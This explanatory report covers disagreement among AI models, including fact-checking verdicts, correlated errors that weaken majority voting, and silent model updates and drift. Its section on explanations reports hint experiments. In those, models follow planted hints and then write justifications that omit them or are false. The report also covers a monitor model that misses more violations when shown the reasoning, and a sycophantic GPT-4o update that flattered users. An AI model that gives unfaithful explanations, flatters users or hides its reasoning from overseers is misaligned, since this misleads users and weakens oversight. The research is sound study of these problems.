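In July 2026, Lenz, a company that runs a fact-checking platform, published *Beyond Benchmarks*, a comparison of five systems on 1,000 claims recently submitted by its users. The systems, all with web search, were Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research. Each rated every claim once as True, Mostly True, Mixed, Mostly False or False, and gave its confidence from 1 to 10. Lenz obtained a full set of verdicts on 997 claims, although an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, stood in for Fable 5 on about 140 of them.

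The models did not all give the same verdict on 63% of the claims. On 40% of all claims, their verdicts were only one step apart, such as True and Mostly True. On the other 23%, they were two or more steps apart, and on 3% of all claims one model answered True while another answered False.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the models used the scale. Gemini chose one of the three middle verdicts for 16% of claims and Sonar for 56%, and the two gave the same verdict only 49% of the time, the lowest rate of any pair. On the claim that slavery is illegal in every country, Gemini answered True, Claude and Grok answered Mostly True, and GPT and Sonar answered False. The models may have interpreted "illegal" differently. The claim that the US Senate had approved a resolution halting hostilities with Iran leaves less room for interpretation, but Claude and Gemini rated it True and Grok rated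 it False.

Lenz had no human verdicts, so it could not measure accuracy. The disagreement among the verdicts still limits how high accuracy can be. If every claim has exactly one correct label, at least 1,130 of the 4,985 verdicts are wrong, even if the most common verdict is always correct. Average accuracy is therefore at most about 77%. Agreement does not guarantee any minimum accuracy, because five identical verdicts can all be wrong.

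Lenz has a commercial interest in showing that one chatbot is not enough, but it released the claims and verdicts for others to check. A more serious limitation is that each model judged each claim only once, so some of the disagreement may be ordinary variation between runs.

A high confidence score was weak evidence that other models would agree. The models gave 76% of their answers a score of 9 or 10, but all five agreed on only 37% of claims. The scores were also hard to compare between models, since Gemini gave a 9 or 10 on 96% of claims and Claude on about half.

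The lowest of the five scores was more informative. When it was 9 or 10, the verdicts were two or more steps apart on 3% of claims, compared with 54% when it was 6 or below. But anyone who has all five scores also has all five verdicts and can see the disagreement directly.

### Reading policy documents

Models may agree on what a document is mainly about but differ on what else it contains. Carvão, Adler and colleagues compared how ChatGPT, Claude and Grok read a since-revoked US rule on which countries could have access to the most powerful American AI systems (*When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations*, May 2026). All three called it a national security document. Given a detailed checklist, ChatGPT and Claude also picked out its cybersecurity safeguards, compliance requirements and audits, while Grok still treated it mainly as an export control.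 The researchers report that Grok put more than 70% of its total score on one policy area in nearly two-thirds of the cases in their dataset.

The full study, *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (July 2026), includes scores from six models on five documents. All six gave their highest score to the same policy area on every document, but their other scores varied widely. For safety and security, Grok 4.1 Thinking gave the AI section of the 2026 US defence authorisation act 19 out of 100, GPT-5.2 gave it 46 and Gemini 3 Pro gave it 55.

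These five documents only weakly support the claim about Grok. Grok put more than 70% of its total score on one area in just one document, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 concentrated its scores more than Grok did in two of the five.

The study can't show which model read the documents best, because its benchmark is a program that measures how closely a document's wording resembles each checklist item. Carvão and colleagues acknowledge that this detects topics, not legal effect. They also used a single prompt. Still, an agency that switched between these models could get a noticeably different account of the same law, so the researchers advise agencies to record the model, version and prompt they used.

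### Why a majority vote may not help

A natural response to such differences is to ask several models and take the majority answer. How much this helps depends on whether the models make their mistakes independently. If three independent models are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896$$

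The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. If the three models always err together, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as each model. The majority can also be less accurate than each model. If exactly two models are wrong on 30% of questions, with each pair wrong together on 10%, each model is still right 80% of the time but the majority is right only 70% of the time.

Shared errors also make a unanimous answer less reliable. When three independent models with 80% accuracy all agree, they are right in 98.5% of cases (0.512 out of 0.520). If three models with the same accuracy always err together, they agree on every question, and their answer is right only 80% of the time.

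### Measuring shared errors

Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so a measure of shared errors has to exclude or correct for agreement on correct answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often they chose the same wrong option. For 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong options at random. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

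Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are closer to the truth or more tempting than others. But more accurate models shared more wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers choosing at random, almost everyone would get at least one interview. When each employer ranked the applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. Some of them may have been unsuitable, but those wrongly rejected would have gained little by applying elsewhere.

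*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduced CAPA, a measure that uses the same formula as kappa but calculates chance agreement from the models' accuracies. Two independent models with 80% accuracy on yes-or-no questions would agree on 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 90%, CAPA is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. If they agree on 68%, it is zero. The full version also uses the probabilities that models assign to each option, so it distinguishes a near-tie from a firm answer. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

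In 2026, two further studies converted correlated errors into an equivalent number of independent judges. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, that number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model on 71.8%. In a simulation with independent errors, the majority vote was right on about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best single model beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Kohli deliberately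 included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable minority readings.

Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap even more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (September 2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was 91% to 93% accurate, but their error correlation was 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would. Together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. A mixed panel of 11 stronger and weaker models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right only 91.5% of the time. Adding different models can therefore make errors more independent without improving the decision.

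Text coding shows the same problem. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models labelled pupils' difficulties in 100 items from maths tutoring dialogues. Their kappa was 0.755 to 0.781 with one another, but only 0.524 to 0.597 with the human consensus. The models tested on split court appeals also agreed with each other more than with the courts. On the exam-style legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting can't identify which one.

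### Disagreement as a flag for human review

Two models that give contradictory answers cannot both be right, so disagreement is a sensible reason to involve a person. If three models are each 80% accurate and err independently, sending every split decision to a reviewer would flag 48 of every 100 questions and catch 9.6 of the 10.4 expected majority errors. If the models always erred together, the rule would flag nothing and miss all 20 errors.

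Kohli's panel falls between these extremes. The nine models were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. Having people review the other 681 items would have caught about nine in ten of the panel's errors, but they would have had to check two-thirds of the work.

Unanimous errors are much more common on some tasks than on others. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), which argues for cross-model consensus, reports that all the models on a panel were wrong together on only 2% to 3% of 198 questions. In those cases the models had usually followed the same convention, such as reporting a chemical's enthalpy per mole. On MedXpertQA, a much harder medical test, *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports that eight candidate answers agreed in the first round on 29% of questions, and 79.0% of those unanimous answers were wrong.

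Showing the models evidence against their answer helps a little. In the same medical study, retrieved counter-evidence overturned 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong unanimous answers and only 3.3% to 5.5% of correct ones.

Agreement among repeated answers from one model has similar limits. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.59 between such agreement and correctness across 265,000 answers to science and maths questions. Agreement was least useful for the most consistent frontier model, which was overconfident but no more accurate.

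How much agreement to require before skipping human review depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) develops this point with votes from 28 models. A publisher worried about endorsing false claims might accept a claim without review only if all the models rate it True. With Lenz's five models, 273 of the 997 claims would pass, and a person would have to check the other 724. The publisher would also need to check a random sample of the 273, because reviewing only the disputed claims would miss the errors that all five models share.

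## Whether stated reasons explain the decision

A person who has to settle a disagreement between models will usually read the explanations that come with the answers. An explanation may cite a rule the reader can look up or contain a mistake the reader can spot, but it is harder to tell from an explanation why the model gave its answer.

Suppose a model rejects a loan application and explains that the applicant's debts are too high for her income. A reviewer can check whether this reason is sound (the figures are right and lenders have good grounds to care about them) and whether it supports a rejection. These checks don't show whether the debts led the model to reject her, since it might have rejected her because of her postcode even if she had no debts. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what produced the answer.

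The faithfulness of an explanation is separate from its quality. The legal expert who read conflicting answers to the same split appeals found no unsound analysis on either side, so sound reasoning could not explain why a run reached one answer rather than the other. The federal judges in the war crimes experiment wrote respectable legal reasons that left out the personal details that affected their decisions. Conversely, if a model copies a wrong answer and its explanation reports this, the explanation is faithful even though the decision is bad.

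### Removing one column from a table

To test faithfulness, an experimenter has to change something in the case and see how the answer is affected. Li, Xu and Li (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations*, do this with tables in which each row is a case. The row lists features such as a person's age and income, and the model predicts an outcome that is known from the original data. They tested nine models on 15 tables covering subjects such as credit, heart disease and votes in the US Congress.

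One table describes 277 breast cancer patients by nine features, with every value coded as a number. A row containing "age=4" and "tumor-size=4" stands for a patient in her fifties with a tumour of 20 to 24 millimetres. The prompt tells the model to act as a clinical oncologist and to answer 1 if the cancer will return and 0 if it won't. In a separate query, the model ranks the features by importance. The researchers then delete one column from every row, ask for the predictions again and measure the loss of accuracy:

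$$\Delta_j = \text{accuracy with all features} - \text{accuracy without feature } j$$

They treat the feature with the largest loss as the one the model relied on most. In an invented example with four features, the model is 70% accurate when given all of them.

| Feature | Model's own ranking | Accuracy without it | Loss (points) | Ranking by loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour size | 1 | 69% | 1 | 3 |
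| Lymph nodes | 2 | 60% | 10 | 1 |
| Age | 3 | 66% | 4 | 2 |
| Left or right breast | 4 | 70% | 0 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation compares the two rankings. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. With $m$ features and a difference $d$ between the two ranks of each,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times (4+1+1+0)}{4 \times 15} = 0.4$$

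This model named tumour size first but lost almost nothing without it, so its account of itself is only partly right.

The real correlations vary enormously from table to table. The averages below are calculated from the individual results that Li and colleagues publish.

| Model | Average correlation | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 0.28 | −0.80 to 0.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.17 | −0.61 to 0.94 |
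| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | −0.45 to 1.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.09 | −0.66 to 1.00 |
| Gemma-4B | 0.08 | −0.94 to 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.07 | −0.60 to 0.80 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.07 | −0.66 to 0.89 |
| Gemma-1B (12 tables) | −0.09 | −1.00 to 1.00 |
| Llama3-3B | −0.29 | −1.00 to 0.39 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models often state reasons that differ from what drives their predictions, but their results are too noisy to support much more than a suspicion. Of the 130 correlations they tested for significance, 16 were significant, while chance alone would produce six or seven. Ten of the 16 were positive and six were negative.

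The wording of the ranking prompt is a bigger problem, because the model is asked which features matter for predicting the outcome rather than which ones it used. On a table about diabetes, GPT-4.1-mini answered that question well, since its ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the features' statistical association with the disease. The ranking's correlation with the model's own losses of accuracy was −0.10.

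Loss of accuracy is also an imperfect measure of how much a model relies on a feature. If deleting a column turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same even though 20 answers have changed. Some models also had little accuracy to lose. Li and colleagues class GPT-4.1-mini as accurate but unfaithful on the breast cancer table. It scored 72.9% there without seeing labelled examples, while predicting "no recurrence" for every patient would have scored 70.8%. It would be fairer to ask the model what drove its own predictions, then remove each feature in turn and count how many predictions change. Repeated runs on the same data would show how many change anyway.

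### Planting a hint

Researchers can also add an influence to a problem and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). They added biasing features to reasoning problems, such as a pattern in the positions of the correct answers or a suggestion from a supposed expert. These features shifted the models' answers, but the models' step-by-step explanations did not mention them.

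In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied the method to reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its working 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). The researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to follow the hints, but often wrote false justifications instead of mentioning them.

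Young repeated the hint test in March 2026 on 12 models with public weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer. A case counted only if the model switched to that answer, which happened in 10,276 of the 29,880 runs with a written hint. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the model acknowledged in its working that it had relied on the hint. The models did so in 69.7% of cases overall, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These rates were little related to the number of parameters a model uses.

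The type of hint and the method of judging both mattered a great deal. The last column comes from a keyword search, and a panel of three other models decided the unclear cases.

| What the hint told the model | Cases | Acknowledged (Claude Sonnet 4) | Acknowledged (keywords and panel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had given this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
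| Data attached to the question list this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods' results differ by 43 percentage points for the professor's opinion. The keyword search counts any mention of the professor as an acknowledgement, whereas Claude had to decide whether the working depended on the professor's opinion. Working that mentions the opinion but argues for the same answer on other grounds could pass the keyword search and fail Claude's test. The method also changes the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 by keywords and panel (98.9%) but seventh by Claude's judgment (68.3%).

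Young ran each question only once with each hint, so some of the switches may be ordinary variation between runs. If a model switched by chance, the hint didn't cause the switch, but the test would still count not mentioning the hint as unfaithful. When another hint only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, 186 of 5,976 answers switched to it, which gives a rough idea of how often chance switches happen. If 186 of the 650 switches in the table's first row were also accidental and unacknowledged, the acknowledgment rate for the rest would be about 50% instead of 35.5%. Chance switches matter less for the other written hints, which changed far more answers.

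DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this experiment, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient and the model may have been updated in between. The rise from 25% and 39% in 2025 to 69.7% in 2026 is therefore not reliable evidence of progress. The rates depend on the hint as well as the model. Young also describes an experiment on 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but less than 2% of helpful ones.

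Most users see only the final answer, which is less revealing than the working. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the models' working referred to the hint, compared with 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets this gap as models systematically suppressing acknowledgement of the hint. A simpler explanation is that the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, which left little room to describe how they reached it.

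An explanation that omits a hint is also not necessarily false. In July 2026, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. Exame reports that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the mention test were faithful by other measures. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to look for arguments for answer B, and those arguments then lead it to choose B. The written steps leave out the opinion but describe part of how the model reached its answer. Still, when a hint repeatedly changes the answer and the written steps never refer to it, the explanation is at least incomplete.

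### Sorting facts from inferences

If a model's explanations leave things out, it might help to make the model set out its reasons in a fixed form before it decides. Lee and Park (2026) tried this in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, using eight Korean-language dilemmas from student life. Their structured prompt required the model to list the facts of the case, then its own inferences, then the emotional or evaluative signals, before choosing an action and giving a reason. One of the two has applied for patents on parts of the method.

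The structured prompt made repeated answers more alike. Lee and Park converted each answer to a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the lists, where a score of 1 means no difference. Across 12 newer models, the average similarity was 0.960 with a plain prompt and 0.985 with the structured one. In another comparison, prompts with irrelevant headings such as colour, animal and weather produced about 45% of the improvement, so some of the gain had nothing to do with reasoning.

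Similar texts can still recommend different actions, so this doesn't show that the models chose consistently. Lee and Park also measured how concentrated the chosen actions were, on a scale where 1 means the same action every time. In the older models, the structured prompt made the explanations more uniform but not the decisions, which scored 0.69 with the plain prompt and 0.65 with the structured one.

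In a more impressive result from the study, the share of decisions that changed fell from 38.5% to 6.9% in the newer models. Both figures come from the structured prompt, but in the rounds that produced the lower one, the model could see its own previous answer. Lee and Park report 8.0% for a plain prompt. Seeing the previous answer therefore explains the fall better than sorting facts from inferences does.

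None of this shows whether the models' choices are correct, as Lee and Park say, and the dilemmas they chose have no right answer. The experiment doesn't test faithfulness either, because a model may list facts in the "facts" box without using them to decide. To find out, the researchers could change one of the listed facts and see whether the chosen action changes.

### What a persuasive explanation is worth

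A reader can check a persuasive explanation as they would any other argument. If the loan applicant's debts really are too high, that is a reason to reject her whether or not it influenced the model. But the reader can't infer that nothing else influenced the answer, or that the model would treat the next applicant with similar debts the same way. This matters most when checking for bias, because an improper influence is the kind that a plausible explanation might omit.

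A persuasive explanation can make a reviewer worse at finding problems. In a simulated security test, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of GPT-6 Astra's actions and missed 19% of those containing a violation. When it also received the full written reasoning, it missed 51%. Exame notes that OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of records or explain why the reviewer did worse, and that in other experiments the reasoning helped reviewers catch problems the actions alone didn't reveal. Reviewers may also have less reasoning to read in future. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found in December 2026 that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, with GPT-6 Astra solving maths problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes.

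Changing the case gives better evidence. The lender could submit the application 20 times as it stands and 20 times with the debts halved. If rejections fall from 18 to 4, the debts matter to the model's decision. If rejections stay at 18, the explanation is in doubt. However, the applicant's income may also be low enough to cause rejection by itself, so the lender should try changing both debts and income. It should then change details left out of the explanation, such as her name or postcode.

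Researchers can also alter the explanation. Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and Young reports that the effect on the final answer varied considerably between tasks. If the answer stays the same despite a serious error in the reasoning, the model probably didn't depend on that step. A related test gives one version of a model a critique written by another version and checks whether the verdict follows the critique. Even if the loan model passed all these tests, the lender would know only why it rejects people, and would still need to know who repays their loans to judge whether it rejects the right ones.

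## Updates behind an unchanged name: ChatGPT in 2023 and after

When a lender runs these tests on a loan model, the results cover only one version of it. If the provider replaces that version but keeps the product's name, the results may no longer apply, and the lender may not notice. This problem became widely known in 2023, when researchers compared versions of ChatGPT's models released three months apart.

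### March and June 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tested the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models then behind ChatGPT. They gave both versions of each model the same prompts at a temperature of 0.1. They scored the answers and measured "mismatch", the share of prompts on which the two versions' final answers differ, ignoring differences in wording or intermediate steps.

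GPT-4's results moved in both directions.

| Task | What the figure counts | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | Correct answers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| US medical licensing questions | Correct answers | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Opinion poll questions | Questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Programming problems | Programs that ran and passed as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Questions that need several Wikipedia searches | Exact matches with the reference answer | 1.2% | 37.8% |

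Mismatch, the share of answers that changed between versions, shows changes that an overall score hides. On the medical questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 4.2 percentage points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. At most 8.2% of the answers went from right to wrong, and at most 4.0% went from wrong to right. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, but 27.9% of its answers changed.

Some of those changes may be ordinary variation between runs of the same version. Chen and colleagues checked this for GPT-3.5 on the opinion poll, where 27% of answers changed between March and June. Two runs of the March version differed on 2.8% of questions and two runs of the June version on 7.0%, so most of the 27% was drift between versions. They did not report the same check for the medical questions.

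### A default answer on a balanced test

The prime number test used 500 primes and 500 composite numbers (numbers with divisors besides 1 and themselves), and the prompt asked the model to think step by step before answering yes or no to whether a number was prime. In March, GPT-4 wrote out its steps in responses that averaged 638 characters. In June the average was 4 characters, because the model skipped the steps and almost always answered just "No".

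The June version classified 98.7% of the numbers as composite. (The paper gives 99.7%, but the two figures it adds together are 49.9% and 48.8%.) Composites that it classified correctly made up 49.9% of the whole set, and primes that it misclassified made up 48.8%. Primes that it classified correctly made up only 1.2%, so its accuracy was 51.1% (49.9% + 1.2%).

In other words, the June version was right about 99.8% of the composites and 2.4% of the primes. If a share $q$ of the test numbers is prime, its expected accuracy is

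$$0.024\,q + 0.998\,(1-q)$$

| Share of primes in the test | Expected accuracy of the June version |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.8% |
| 11% | 89.1% |
| 50% | 51.1% |
| 90% | 12.1% |
| 100% | 2.4% |

About 11% of the whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime, so the same model would have scored 89% on a test of numbers picked at random from that range. Its score depends almost entirely on the proportion of primes the experimenter includes in the test.

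The missing steps explain part of the fall. When Chen and colleagues asked the March version of GPT-4 for only a yes or no, its accuracy was 59.6%, so writing out the steps had added about 24 points. The June version scored about 50% whether or not the prompt asked for steps. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Its March version tended to write "No" first and then reason its way to the right conclusion, which counted as a wrong answer, while the June version reasoned before answering.

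### Lost ability or changed behaviour

Journalists asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. One of the researchers, James Zou, told Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, went further and argued that the paper contained no evidence of lost ability. They distinguish a model's capabilities (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt). Models acquire their capabilities in pre-training, which is so expensive that developers don't repeat it for an update. Developers instead update models by fine-tuning, which is cheaper and can strongly affect behaviour. A changed answer may therefore mean only that the old prompt no longer brings out an ability the model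 still has.

Narayanan and Kapoor also found a flaw in the test. In the first version of the paper, which they were reviewing, all 500 test numbers were prime, so a model that called every number prime would have scored 100% and one that called every number composite would have scored zero. They therefore tried 500 composites and found that GPT-4 had almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June. They concluded that both versions were equally bad at the task.

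In their revision, Chen and colleagues fixed the test set by adding the 500 composites. The March version's 84.0% on this set suggests that it was doing more than guessing "prime", but it could have got that score by looking at the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from all those between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of those end in 5 or an even digit. A model that called these numbers composite and everything else prime would be right on all the primes and 67% of the composites, or about 84% overall. This shortcut would fail on the composites Narayanan and Kapoor used, which were products of two primes with no factor below 30. The match between the two scores doesn't prove that GPT-4 worked this way.

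The critics had also complained that the March version listed the divisors it needed to check and then gave a result without dividing. The revision reprints one such answer, about the number 19,997, and a second run in which the model worked out each division. Chen and colleagues inspected eight answers in detail and found the logic mostly sound and seven of the conclusions correct, but eight answers are too few to show how often the model actually worked through the divisions.

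The revision largely supports the critics on programming. The June version added formatting marks around its programs, which stopped them from running as delivered. With the extra text removed, the pass rate rose from 52% in March to 70% in June, so the newer version wrote better programs. The gain on the Wikipedia questions also came partly from formatting, since the March version sometimes found the right answer but didn't present it in the form the search software required.

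The revision attributes much of the drift to GPT-4 following instructions less closely. One test of this asked for a yes or no in square brackets, and compliance fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. The June version used the brackets but capitalised the first letter of the answer. A program looking for the exact text would fail nearly every time because of this change, though a person would hardly notice it.

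Narayanan and Kapoor summed up their view in October 2023 by noting that users needed slightly different prompts to bring out the capability. They accept that a change in behaviour can harm users as much as a loss of ability, because prompts that used to work stop working. Changes in behaviour matter just as much when models make decisions. If an update changes a model's default answer to loan applications from "approve" to "reject", applicants don't get their loans, even if a better prompt would have led the model to approve them.

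### Snapshots, moving names and retirement

Chen and colleagues compared two snapshots that OpenAI offered openly, gpt-4-0314 and gpt-4-0613. A program that requested either by its full name would have stayed on that snapshot, while one that requested plain "gpt-4" got whichever snapshot the name pointed to at the time. By 2026 the name pointed to the June 2023 snapshot, gpt-4-0613, according to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of models it is retiring.

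Cloud services can also change the model a customer uses. Microsoft told customers in *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements* that deployments of two 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 would move to a newer version from 13 November 2024 if they were set to update automatically. A hospital's software could therefore switch models without anyone at the hospital changing the code.

Requesting a snapshot only postpones the change, because providers eventually shut down old versions. OpenAI shut down the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on 26 March 2026 and scheduled the June version and the undated GPT-4 name for shutdown on 23 October. After that date, nobody can repeat the 2023 comparison through OpenAI's standard service.

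Users may also have less time to prepare than they expect. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires less. But on 14 October 2026 it gave three months' notice for several GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots, without giving a reason in its list. The recommended replacements also change. In August OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5, and by mid-November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on the old and new models before they switch.

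### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI has often changed a model on ChatGPT's website without changing the model's name. It released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began releasing another on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. It didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

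The new version was sycophantic. OpenAI's first statement about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called it "overly flattering or agreeable". The new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, someone using "GPT-4o" could have had the old version, the new one, the new one with different instructions, and the old one again.

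Landon and colleagues finished testing GPT-4o on their hospital cases on the same website on 8 April, about two weeks before the update. If they had continued until the end of the month, their five runs per case could have come from more than one version, and they couldn't have told this from the model's name.

OpenAI explained that several changes that had each looked beneficial combined badly. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

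In OpenAI's tests, the update generally scored well on fixed sets of questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of the tests that could have delayed the release measured sycophancy. Using structured cases to look for drift has the same weakness, since a set of medical questions won't reveal that a new version marks essays more harshly or accepts more scientific papers.

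### Detecting an update that nobody announced

Asking a model many questions every day is an expensive way to check whether it has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper method, which uses the probabilities the model assigns to possible first tokens of its reply. Some providers return the logarithms of these probabilities for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. The researchers send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the log probabilities. Most updates alter weights throughout a model, so even this meaningless prompt tends to give slightly different probabilities afterwards.

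The numbers also vary a little when nothing has changed, so the method compares averages. If $\bar{a}_i$ and $\bar{b}_i$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in an earlier and a later group of replies, the distance between the groups is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i - \bar{b}_i\right|$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens. Suppose one token's average goes from −0.5 to −0.8 and another's from −1.2 to −1.0. Then $S$ is (0.3 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.25. To see whether that is more than noise, the researchers mix all the replies together, split them at random into two groups and recalculate $S$, many times over. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give a distance of 0.25 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

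Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered copies of five small open models. It could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, though all the methods they compared had trouble detecting LoRA, a lighter kind of fine-tuning. Using the method to check a model every hour for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices. Repeating a set of algebra questions instead would cost $332, and this approach was somewhat less accurate at telling altered copies from originals.

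They then monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model offered by a particular provider, every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes. OpenAI, xAI and Azure had 3 of these in a combined 11.3 years of monitoring, while the other seven providers had 34 in 31.5 years, a rate about four times as high. All 34 involved models with public weights. A company that hosts such a model can compress it or change the software that runs it, even though a downloaded copy stays fixed.

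The researchers found no suspected changes in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. At the average rate for the whole group, there would have been about six. However, in this part of the study they flagged only shifts at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's recent average, so they could have missed smaller updates. They also had no confirmed changes to check their results against. Of the four providers they asked, two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of those, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

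The method can't show what changed or whether any decision would be different. One of the alerts probably reflected a superficial change in how the provider converted tokens to text. The method works best as a signal for a team to rerun its structured cases. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

People can also rate a model's answers week by week, which is slower but measures quality directly. *Human-anchored longitudinal comparison of generative AI with a bias-calibrated LLM-as-judge* (Wiese, 2026) reports a preregistered study that gave three models the same 240 prompts for ten weeks. Human raters who didn't know which model wrote each answer scored its correctness from 0 to 5. One model stayed steady, one improved and one got worse in the middle of the study. The scores of the model that got worse had a variance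 of 0.06 within a day and 0.98 across weeks, so ordinary variation between runs can't explain the drop.

But Wiese calls the models only A, B and C, so no one can check the result against a provider's release dates. The paper should also have identified its LLM judge more clearly. It names a March 2025 release of GPT-4 Turbo, but the only dated snapshot that OpenAI lists under that name is from April 2024.

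### The same 719 hypotheses a year later

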